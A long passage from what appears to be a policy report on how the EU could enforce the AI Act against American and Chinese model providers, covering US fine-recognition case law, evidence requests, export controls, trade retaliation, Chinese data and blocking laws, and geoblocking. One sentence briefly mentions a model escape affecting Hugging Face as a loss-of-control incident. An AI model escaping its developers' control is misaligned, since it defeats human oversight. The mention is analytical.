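None of these companies was fined while it had many paying customers in the EU but no office or other assets there. Some Chinese AI laboratories may be in that position, selling access to their models over the internet from computers in Asia. The nearest comparisons are WhatsApp in 2014 and OpenAI in early 2023. Both cooperated, but both were building up their European business at the time. A laboratory with no such plans might leave a fine unpaid and keep its European revenue for as long as customers could reach its service.

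## How US law and policy could block or help enforcement

When an American provider keeps no assets in the EU, the Commission can collect a fine only with the help of a US court. US courts do not normally collect fines for foreign governments. They may be more willing to help gather evidence, although the US government could forbid a provider from handing over its technology.

### Why a US court would probably not collect a fine

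Courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's criminal penalties and taxes, and in the United States this rule also covers regulatory fines. In *Wisconsin v Pelican Insurance Co* (1888), the US Supreme Court refused to help Wisconsin collect a penalty from a Louisiana insurer that had not filed the returns a Wisconsin statute required. The Court held that the rule extends to "all suits in favour of the state for the recovery of pecuniary penalties". An AI provider fined for withholding documents from the AI Office would be in much the same position as that insurer, and US courts are unlikely to give a foreign authority more help than they gave an American state.

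Four years later, in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court explained how to recognise a penalty. A New York law made company directors who signed false statements about the company's capital personally liable for its debts. Collis Huntington, a creditor, won a judgment under that law against Henry Attrill, a director, and tried to enforce it in Maryland. Maryland's highest court refused because it considered the liability a penalty. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a law is penal in this sense if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public, and that New York's law instead gave a private creditor a way to recover money.

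By that test, an AI Act fine is a penalty. A public authority imposes it, Article 101 requires it to be dissuasive, and the money goes to the EU budget rather than to anyone the provider has harmed.

State law leads to the same result. The ALI Adviser's *N.J. Legislation Follows Foreign Relations Law Restatement* explains that state law largely governs the recognition of foreign judgments, and that many states have adopted one of two model laws. The *1962 Uniform Act* excludes any judgment for "taxes, a fine or other penalty". Its 2005 successor, which California has adopted, keeps the exclusion and requires the party seeking recognition to prove that the act applies, according to *Appendix 12-D. Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act*. The 2005 act also covers only court judgments, and a Commission fine is an administrative decision. If the provider appealed to the EU courts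 and lost, the Commission would have a court judgment in its favour, but the debt would still be a fine, which both acts exclude.

Under these rules, an American judge could still choose to enforce an EU fine. The 2005 act allows courts to recognise judgments it does not cover out of comity, the courtesy that legal systems show one another, and the traditional rule allows courts to refuse to enforce foreign fines but does not require them to. Enforcement is very unlikely, however, while the US government openly opposes EU fines on American companies.

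### Penalties payable to private parties

US courts are more likely to enforce a foreign penalty if the money goes to a private person. Yves Sicre de Fontbrune, who owned the copyright in photographs of Picasso's works, won a French court order against Alan Wofsy, an art editor in California. After Wofsy breached the order, a French court awarded de Fontbrune €2 million in *astreinte*, a sum that French courts set in advance for disobeying an order.

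A federal court in California dismissed de Fontbrune's attempt to enforce the award. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived it, holding that this astreinte was not a "fine or other penalty". The judges' reasons, quoted by Courthouse News, were that the French court had imposed it in a civil action and that it was payable to the copyright holder. The case then continued over other defences. The lower court ruled for Wofsy in 2019, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in July 2022.

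US courts may refuse to collect a foreign penalty that serves a public purpose. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American website, or pay 100,000 francs a day. Two private associations, including LICRA, had brought the case, but the order enforced a ban in French criminal law. Yahoo asked a court in California to declare the order unenforceable, arguing that it violated the US constitutional right to free speech. In *Yahoo v. LICRA* (2006), the Ninth Circuit dismissed Yahoo's suit, though the majority disagreed about why. According to the leading opinion, it was extremely unlikely that any American court would collect the penalty.

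The daily penalties that the AI Office can impose on chatbot companies resemble the penalty in the Yahoo case more than the one in the Wofsy case, because they punish disobedience to a public authority and the money does not go to anyone who was harmed. The Yahoo case also suggests that an American provider could struggle to get an early US ruling against an EU fine, because an American judge may see no dispute to decide if the Commission has not tried to collect in the United States.

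Compensation awarded to individuals is easier to enforce abroad than a fine. If an AI product injured someone in Lyon and a French court awarded damages against its Californian maker, the uniform acts could apply. The maker could still contest enforcement, for example by arguing that the French court had no jurisdiction over it, but not merely because the damages were awarded abroad.

### Obtaining documents through a US court

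The Commission could seek evidence through a US court. Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code lets a district court order a person or company in its district to produce documents or testimony for use before a foreign tribunal. The tribunal or any interested person can apply.

In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), AMD had complained to the European Commission that Intel was abusing its market power, and asked a federal court in California to order Intel to produce documents for the case. The US Supreme Court held that the Commission qualified as a tribunal that US courts may assist, because it decides competition cases, subject to review by the EU courts. It also held that judges may refuse such requests and should consider whether the foreign authority wants the help. The Commission had told the Supreme Court that it did not want the help, and the California court later denied AMD's request.

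The same reasoning could apply to the AI Act, because the Commission also decides whether a model provider has broken the rules. If a laboratory in San Francisco with no European presence ignored a request for information, the Commission could ask the federal court there to order it to produce the documents. The Commission could also seek testimony from former employees or documents from a cloud company, which Article 91 of the AI Act does not let it demand.

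The provider would probably object that the request was too broad or endangered its trade secrets, and a judge could narrow it. The statute covers documents and testimony, so it would be an awkward basis for ordering weeks of model testing. The Commission would also have to explain why it now wanted help it had once declined. But the procedure has a large advantage over a letter from the Commission, because an American judge can punish a company in San Francisco for disobeying. Nobody appears to have tried the procedure under the AI Act.

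### Whether export controls could forbid access

US export law could prevent a provider from giving the Commission or its experts a model's weights or source code. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department applies through regulations. Under those regulations, an export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a provider in California shows controlled source code to a French engineer visiting its office, the law generally treats this as an export to France. Testing a model at the provider's premises therefore doesn't always avoid these restrictions.

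Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. Most ordinary commercial software can go to Belgium without one. US export controls generally don't cover model weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, so an American open model would cause few difficulties.

The Commerce Department briefly had a specific rule for closed models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Companies based in 18 partner countries were largely exempt, but only ten of the 27 EU member states, including Belgium, were on that list. The Commission might therefore have easily received a copy of a model's weights in Brussels, while sending one to an expert in Warsaw or Vienna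 could have required a licence. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was withdrawing the framework and would not enforce it.

No general rule appears to have replaced it for exports of weights to EU countries, but the department can act against a single company. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A separate presidential order that month, on giving the government early access to new models, disclaimed any licensing requirement.

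The Anthropic case shows that the department can act quickly. A provider with a four-week deadline from the AI Office could receive a conflicting order from the department before the deadline passed. The case also suggests that the department is willing to restrict the use of a model that stays on its developer's servers. Lawyers have usually assumed that sending questions to such a model does not count as receiving an export of its software. If that assumption no longer holds, even remote testing from Brussels could need US approval.

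A provider that wanted to avoid a Commission evaluation might welcome such an order, which would also give it the kind of written refusal that the Nuctech subsidiaries could not show the EU court. The Commission could reduce the risk by asking for weights and source code only when it could not answer its question with remote tests, and by choosing experts in countries to which the department rarely restricts exports.

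### Threats of retaliation

The US government can also make enforcement costly for the EU as a whole. Its main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits tariffs and other sanctions against countries whose trade practices the United States finds unreasonable or discriminatory. Section 301 has become more important since the Supreme Court struck down President Donald Trump's broadest tariffs (Hallam, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*). The tariffs need not affect the industry in dispute, so a disagreement about an AI model could lead to duties on cars or wine.

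Washington has repeatedly threatened to respond to EU digital laws:

- In August 2025, Trump said he would impose additional tariffs and restrict exports of technology and chips unless countries revoked digital taxes and laws he considered discriminatory, according to National Technology News' *EU rejects tariff threat as Trump attacks digital services rules*.
- In December 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) warned of fees or restrictions on foreign services. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the office named European companies, including SAP, DHL and the French AI developer Mistral. It also promised similar treatment for countries that copied the EU, as MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025) reported.
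- In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

The most serious threat came in July 2026. American lawmakers were already urging Trump to open a Section 301 trade case over the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer responded that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union*, 2026). The next day Trump announced an immediate investigation and predicted that the EU would have to reverse the penalties completely.

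TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) pointed out that this announcement did not open a case. USTR would normally have to publish a notice, define the scope, invite comments and, where appropriate, hold hearings before choosing tariffs. USTR does not appear to have since published a formal notice of an investigation into the fines.

### What the US government has actually done

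The tariffs now in force have other official grounds. A 50% duty on European steel and aluminium has applied since June 2025. In July 2026 the White House announced double-digit tariffs on more than 60 countries for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). USTR opened Section 301 investigations into excess manufacturing capacity in March 2026 and proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods in November, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026).

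These tariffs still affect digital enforcement because the US government can offer to lower them. *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026) reports that it made easier digital rules a condition for reducing the steel duty.

People familiar with the matter expect the Commission to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, when USTR may still be deciding on the 15% tariff. The same commissioners must approve both trade policy and AI enforcement. The pending tariff decision would not be a legal reason to delay, but it could make an informal settlement more attractive.

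In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, wrote to 13 technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. He warned that they could break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy or security to satisfy a foreign government. The letter named the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws.

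The FTC letter did not prohibit compliance with the AI Act. Giving test results to the Commission does not censor Americans or expose their private messages. A conflict is easier to imagine if the Commission required a provider to change how its model answers political questions and the provider made the same change worldwide. The provider could avoid most of that risk by changing only the version it offers in Europe. A request for chat logs that included American users' conversations would also need care.

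On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions. The best known was Thierry Breton, who was the EU commissioner for the internal market when the EU adopted the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The others ran organisations that campaign against online hatred or disinformation. None was a serving official of the AI Office, but the ban could still worry academics who are considering evaluating models for the Commission, since many attend American conferences or collaborate with American universities.

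The Justice Department's application to support X's appeal against a Digital Services Act fine is the most conventional of these measures, because it leaves the decision to the EU's judges.

### How the Commission has replied

In public, the Commission has refused to trade its laws for lower tariffs. After Trump's threat in August 2025, its spokesperson Paula Pinho called regulating economic activity in the EU a "sovereign right". In December, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told Bloomberg that the EU would protect its "tech sovereignty" (Bloomberg Government's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules*, 2025). The Commission also condemned the visa bans and asked the US government to explain them.

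The Commission's enforcement record mostly supports these statements. US trade officials visited Brussels in November 2025 and linked the steel duty to digital rules. Ten days later, the Commission opened a competition investigation into Meta's policy on AI services in WhatsApp (Corlin, *EU Commission hits Meta with antitrust probe despite US pressure*, 2025). It fined X the following day and Google in July 2026.

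The Commission has also shown signs of caution. Corlin and Tadeo wrote in April 2026 that it had begun to emphasise cooperation rather than fines. Šefčovič had just agreed to a "digital dialogue" with Washington, while insisting that the EU could not give up anything in its legislation. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Greer describing discussions with the Commission on the Digital Markets Act as the first ever. Outsiders cannot tell whether such talks have softened or delayed particular decisions.

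The EU also has a lot of trade at risk. In March 2026 the Commission estimated that 7% of EU exports faced American tariffs above the 15% limit in the summer 2025 trade deal, Euronews reported. A dispute over one AI model would be a small part of the trade relationship, and governments of exporting countries might ask whether the case was worth the risk to their exports.

### American criticism of the AI Act itself

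American officials have criticised the AI Act less often than the EU's laws on platforms. Trump's August 2025 threat listed digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulations, but not AI laws. Most of their criticism of the Act came in early 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening controls on its technology companies. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice.

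The Trump administration may have objected relatively little to the AI Act because there have been no fines under it to object to. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* notes that Trump ordered the US Trade Representative in February 2025 to examine the two platform laws and digital taxes. The administration could easily extend the same complaints to a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic. However, its conflict with Anthropic in June makes it harder to predict how strongly it would defend every American developer.

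### Where the two sides could cooperate

The joint statement on the EU-US trade deal of August 2025 committed both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". It did not mention the AI Act, and the Commission maintained that its digital laws were not part of the deal. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from reaching countries of concern. That plan could help enforcement, because the Commerce Department would have less reason to forbid the Commission's evaluators access to an American model if they met standards the department had accepted.

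The EU and US began technical contacts under President Joe Biden. In April 2024 the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, agreed on a dialogue through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Corlin and Tadeo describe the council as obsolete. The AI Office and the US body have also taken part in an international network of government AI evaluators, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has run joint testing exercises.

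This network can help the AI Office design better tests, but it is not a channel for confidential evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to their models, but those voluntary agreements do not entitle the Commission to the test results. The Commission could ask the companies for any test reports they received, if American secrecy rules let them share these.

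California law may help EU enforcement more than US federal policy does. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

| Subject | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ for systemic risk |
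| Managing large risks | Large developers publish a safety framework | Providers assess and reduce risks, and give the AI Office documentation on request |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger | Report to the AI Office without undue delay |
| Internal use of models | Large developers send the state summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Coverage disputed |
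| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The overlap makes it harder for a large Californian developer to argue that the EU's demands are impossible or foreign to American practice. The AI Office can also compare a company's published safety framework with what the company tells it. If the framework promised a test that was missing from the company's answer to a request for information, officials could ask about the omission.

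California's SB 53 keeps incident reports and the summaries on internal use confidential, so the AI Office cannot simply download them. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury, so an escape like the one that affected Hugging Face would not clearly qualify. California might therefore never receive a report of such an event, even if the AI Act required one.

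The federal government may also try to remove such state rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force succeeded against SB 53, American developers would lose one legal reason to prepare information that the AI Office also wants.

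## How Chinese law and policy could block or help enforcement

A Chinese laboratory may need its government's permission before it sends documents to the AI Office. Several Chinese laws restrict what companies may give foreign authorities, and since April 2026 China's Ministry of Justice has been able to ban cooperation with a particular foreign investigation. It has done so twice, both times for EU investigations, neither of which concerned AI.

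| Chinese rule | What it forbids | Who can permit it | Whether it covers an AI Office request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies | "Competent authorities", which the law does not name | Probably |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Giving those bodies personal information stored in China | The same | Probably, if the material contains personal information |
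| State secrets law | Giving classified information to foreigners | The state bodies responsible for the information | Rarely, but a company may be unable to tell |
| Blocking rules of 2021 | Obeying a foreign measure after the commerce ministry has forbidden it | Commerce ministry | Almost certainly not |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Helping to carry out discriminatory foreign restrictions | The law names nobody | Probably not |
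| Decree 835 of 2026 | Helping to carry out a measure that the justice ministry has declared improper | Justice ministry | Only after such a declaration |
| Export controls | Exporting listed technology | Commerce authorities, for restricted technology | Possibly, for source code and unpublished weights |

### Data stored in China

Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without approval. The Chinese term for law enforcement covers administrative regulators as well as police. The AI Office investigates companies and prepares fines, so a laboratory would be unwise to assume that Article 36 does not apply.

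The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) noted that the law does not identify the competent authority. A laboratory with a four-week deadline could spend part of that time finding out which authority to ask.

Breaching Article 36 can lead to a fine of up to 5 million yuan, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). That is roughly €600,000, far below the AI Act's ceiling of at least €15 million. A laboratory in Hangzhou may still fear the Chinese fine more, because the Chinese authorities can collect it and also suspend the company's business.

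Article 36 has two gaps that help the AI Office. It covers only data stored in China, so it does not stop a representative in Brussels from handing over a copy of the technical documentation it already holds. It also covers only disclosure to foreign authorities, so it should not prevent a laboratory from publishing a training summary on its website.

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban for personal information. The maximum fine under that law is 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Most technical documentation contains little personal information, and a laboratory can remove employees' names from it. Personal information is harder to remove from chat logs and samples of training data.

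### State secrets

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Information normally becomes a state secret only when an authorised body classifies it, so the test results of an ordinary commercial chatbot should not qualify. Results for a model trained on government data or adapted for a ministry are more likely to qualify.

China's Criminal Law also punishes people who unlawfully give foreigners "intelligence", which can include sensitive but unclassified information. The offence can carry a life sentence, or the death penalty if it causes particularly grave harm. An engineer will probably refuse to send a document that might count as intelligence if the alternative to risking prison in China is an EU fine on the employer.

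### Rules against foreign sanctions

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, issued general blocking rules in January 2021. Article 2 of the *阻断外国法律与措施不当域外适用办法* (2021) limits them to foreign measures that improperly restrict Chinese companies' normal business with third countries. An AI Office request for test results doesn't restrict business with a third country. Even an order to withdraw a Chinese model from the EU would affect only trade with the EU. On 2 May 2026, the ministry used the rules against American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of buying Iranian oil, a case much closer to the rules' purpose.

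The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (*中华人民共和国反外国制裁法*), which the National People's Congress Standing Committee adopted in 2021, targets "discriminatory restrictive measures" that foreign states use to contain or suppress China. The AI Office's August requests are hard to call discriminatory because they went to more than 30 providers from several countries under the same law. A series of fines on Chinese laboratories alone would look more discriminatory.

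In 2025 the Chinese government widened its powers to impose countermeasures through rules implementing the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, *实施《中华人民共和国反外国制裁法》的规定*. Article 3 also allows countermeasures against foreign organisations and individuals whose conduct endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests. Chinese companies can sue as well, and White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* mentions one publicly reported claim for damages against a party accused of implementing foreign restrictions.

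### The 2026 ban on helping foreign investigations

Decree 835, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in April 2026, is the most serious obstacle to enforcement. Under Article 6, reproduced in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), the Ministry of Justice decides whether a foreign measure is improper. It considers international law, the link between the conduct and the foreign state, the harm to Chinese interests, and any other factor it finds relevant. Once the ministry announces that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so.

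The ministry's two announcements concerned EU foreign subsidy investigations of Nuctech and the retailer JD.com. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* points out that the second did not dispute the EU's right to review JD.com's planned takeover of a German retailer. It apparently targeted EU demands for information about operations in China. A ministry spokesperson called those demands extensive and unnecessary, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026).

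A request for training records stored in Hangzhou could provoke the same complaint. The AI Office can reduce that risk by asking for specific documents and explaining why it needs each one. Its requests also don't involve Chinese banks or state subsidies, which made the earlier investigations especially sensitive. But the criteria are so broad that the ministry could block an AI Act request whenever the Chinese government wanted it to.

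The consequences for a laboratory depend on whether the ministry issues a general announcement, which applies to everyone, or a prohibition order under Article 13, which is addressed to a particular company or person. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that violating a prohibition order can lead to fines, travel restrictions, and limits on trade and data transfers. A company that ignored only a general announcement would apparently face an official interview, an order to correct its conduct, and lawsuits from Chinese companies it had harmed. CMS found that the ministry had not yet issued any prohibition orders.

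The decree can also affect those who help the AI Office. Chinese authorities can put foreign organisations and individuals on a "Malicious Entity List" if they take part in an improper measure. For example, a university in Munich that tested a Chinese model for the AI Office could have its assets in China frozen and lose its Chinese research partners. A law firm in Brussels that acted as a laboratory's representative could face similar treatment for handing over its client's file. China had not publicly used the list by August, but a law firm with an office in Shanghai might still decline to represent such a laboratory.

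A Chinese company can ask the ministry for permission to cooperate, explaining why and how much help it wants to give. CMS knows of no public example. Applying would still be worthwhile, because EU judges have asked whether companies sought permission before refusing to comply.

Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, argues that neither EU nor Chinese law excuses a company's conduct because another state compelled it. This claim is too broad for EU competition law, but it is a fair warning to an AI lab facing a case under the AI Act.

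### Export controls on models and algorithms

China has required a licence to export some AI technology since August 2020, when it added personalised recommendation algorithms and certain interactive technologies to its export control list.

On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed adding 23 more AI technologies to its export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Other technologies would need a licence. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the final rules may differ.

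According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft AI export rules would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. They would not cover technology that is already public, or access through APIs, websites, apps or online software services. The AI Office's testers could therefore send questions to a model in Hangzhou or download a published model without a Chinese licence. The testers might need a licence to receive source code or unpublished weights.

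The legal status of remote white-box testing is less clear. If testers in Brussels use an API to read a model's internal values, the laboratory could call this exempt API access, but a Chinese official could call it a transfer of technology.

China could also restrict overseas access to its best models. The Straits Times (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, reported in July that officials had discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued a month later that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Such restrictions would keep some powerful models off the EU market without any action by the Commission, but Europeans could keep using models they had already downloaded.

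### Whether a Chinese court would enforce an EU fine

A Chinese court would almost certainly refuse to enforce a fine under the AI Act. China's Civil Procedure Law allows courts to recognise the final judgments of foreign courts on the basis of a treaty or reciprocity. A Commission decision is not a court judgment, and the EU has no treaty with China on the subject.

China has judicial assistance treaties with several member states, including France, Italy and Spain, but their rules on judgments cover civil and commercial matters. A Commission fine would still be a regulatory fine, and so fall outside those rules, even if a Spanish authority attached an enforcement order to the decision or the EU courts upheld it. Chinese judges can also refuse recognition to protect sovereignty or the public interest.

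The Civil Procedure Law also forbids foreign bodies from serving documents or gathering evidence in China without permission. If the Commission couriers a decision to Hangzhou, the laboratory could argue that the delivery was illegal under Chinese law, though the decision could still be valid in the EU if it reached the company. Evaluators who travelled to China to test a model on the laboratory's premises would take a greater risk, so they should not go without Chinese approval.

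### How Chinese models reach European users

A fine or a request for documents has very different effects depending on how a Chinese model reaches Europe.

| Route | Who controls the running model | Money in Europe that a fine could reach |
|---|---|---|
| App or website run from Asia | Laboratory | Little, if the service is free |
| Paid API run from Asia | Laboratory | Sums that EU customers owe |
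| Open weights on the user's own computers | User | Usually none |
| Open weights hosted by a European or American cloud company | Cloud company | Only fees that the cloud company owes the laboratory, if any |
| European product built on the model under a contract | Depends on the contract | Fees that the European company owes the laboratory |

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing earns €3 million a year from an API for EU customers, and the Commission fines it €12 million, equal to four years of its European revenue. The laboratory could refuse to pay and lose nothing until the Commission found customers who still owed it money, and customers who pay in advance owe nothing. A laboratory that only published open weights would have no European revenue to lose.

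*EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure. The AI Office can do the same, but a laboratory that never deals with Europeans has little reason to explain how it trained the model or tested it for risks.

European businesses have also begun to use Chinese models in their own products. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing industrial products, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by moving to a DeepSeek model. The article attributes some of the demand to the American export controls that briefly took Anthropic's best models offline in June, since a company running open weights on its own computers does not depend on a foreign supplier's servers.

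Huxiu warns that a Chinese company that puts its model on a European cloud server may need an export licence and a data security review. The October draft would simplify licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. If a company opened a data centre in Frankfurt under that option, the Commission would have assets it could seize.

### What the four laboratories have published

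DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have published far more about their models than about their compliance with EU law. Maynard found no training summary from any of them, and none was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice. According to Huxiu, Chinese model makers were also missing from the separate code on labelling AI-generated content, and Lenovo was the only Chinese signatory it could name. It is unclear whether the four have prepared the documentation the Act requires, because providers give it to the AI Office rather than the public.

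Their technical reports are still useful evidence. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, for example, states that about 37 billion parameters are active for each word fragment and that training used 14.8 trillion fragments. At a common estimate of six operations per active parameter per fragment, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The threshold is based on computation, so Huxiu's comparison of it to about 70 billion parameters is unreliable. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and is still below the threshold. DeepSeek's newer models may have passed it, and the AI Office could make the same calculation for any model whose developer publishes these figures.

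In September 2025, after new Chinese labelling rules took effect, DeepSeek published a general description of its models and training data. The description could serve as a starting point for the training-data summary the EU requires, but it does not follow the Commission's template.

There is less evidence of safety frameworks. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu promised that by February 2025 it would publish a framework for managing severe risks, but it appears not to have done so by then. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu were among 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in China, including to test their models for dangerous behaviour. These promises don't show whether a company has assessed the systemic risks of a particular model, as Article 55 requires.

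DeepSeek's record under data protection law is mixed. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) reports that the company did not appoint an EU representative under the GDPR until late May 2025, months after Italy's regulator had banned its chatbot. In South Korea, the regulator engaged with the company and its service resumed within ten weeks. The South Korean case shows that DeepSeek can cooperate with a foreign regulator, at least when this restores access to a market.

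### Why a laboratory might comply anyway

European business customers have the most direct influence. A company like Siemens needs technical information to meet its own duties, and its contract can require a Chinese laboratory to supply it. If the laboratory refused, Siemens could choose another model. A cloud company that sells access to a Chinese model could make a similar demand. Users who download open weights for free have no such contract.

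Alibaba has more to lose than the other three because it has European cloud and retail businesses. Its marketplace AliExpress already deals with the Commission under the Digital Services Act, and neither of the justice ministry's two announcements under Decree 835 concerned that Act. This suggests that Beijing tolerates some EU demands for information. But AliExpress would not automatically have to pay a fine imposed on the Alibaba company that provides Qwen.

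A laboratory may also want to open a European office later, when an old fine could still be enforceable. Yicai Global's *Compliance, Not Tech, Is First Hurdle for Chinese AI Firms Going Global* quotes a Chinese lawyer, Gu Zhaoqin, who advises AI companies to build compliance into their products from the start. That is good advice for Zhipu or Moonshot if they want large European customers, but it is much less persuasive for a laboratory that sees its open releases as free publicity.

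Complying would not always require much new work. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of public chatbots to explain the source, scale and type of their training data to Chinese regulators on request. A provider that can do this has most of what it needs for the training data summary the EU requires, although it may lack a copyright policy that meets EU standards.

### Talks between the EU and China

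The EU and China have discussed AI and data, but no arrangement for handling AI Act requests is publicly known. Their digital dialogue covered AI regulation in September 2023. In August 2024 they set up another channel on data transfers, mainly to help European companies in China send non-personal data abroad. In September 2026, according to AsiaOne, the United States and China went further by creating a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The EU could seek a similar channel, through which the AI Office might learn of an accident in a Chinese laboratory sooner than it would through a formal request.

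Chinese law leaves room for an agreement. Article 4 of Decree 835 allows both sides' authorities to consult when they claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, and Article 36 of the Data Security Law allows Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests on the basis of reciprocity. The AI Office could test this by requesting something narrow, such as the risk assessment of a single model. In return, the Chinese government would probably expect Mistral and other European developers to answer similar questions from Chinese regulators.

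## Keeping a model off the EU market in practice

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can address a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model only to its provider. If the provider refuses, the Commission has to find someone else who can keep people in the EU from using the model. Other laws cover app stores, cloud companies and internet providers, and national authorities or courts usually apply them.

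| Point of control | Power over models in the AI Act | Other possible legal basis | How users could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own geoblocking | Article 93 request, backed by a fine | Data protection orders | Virtual private network (VPN) |
| App stores | None | Reports of illegal content; orders under national or product safety law | Website, or direct download on Android |
| Cloud companies that resell the model | None | The same | Cloud service outside the EU |
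| Model-hosting sites | None | The same | Copies on other sites |
| Payment services | None | Seizure of money owed to a fined provider | Free services |
| Internet providers | None | Court orders, product safety law or EU sanctions | VPN |
| European businesses using the model | Only if the business has become its provider | National powers over AI systems | Private use of an existing copy |

### Geoblocking by the provider

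A provider can identify most European users by their internet address, phone number or payment card, and refuse to serve them. This is cheap and quick, but users can get around internet address checks with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. Blocking also requires the provider's cooperation, which Italy's Garante has sought twice, succeeding once and failing once.

The first attempt came on 30 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets regulators limit or ban data processing. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it on 28 April, after making enough of the changes the Garante had listed on 11 April. *DeepSeek One Year Later* attributes the quick return to OpenAI's constructive approach.

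Many Italians apparently evaded the block on ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose.

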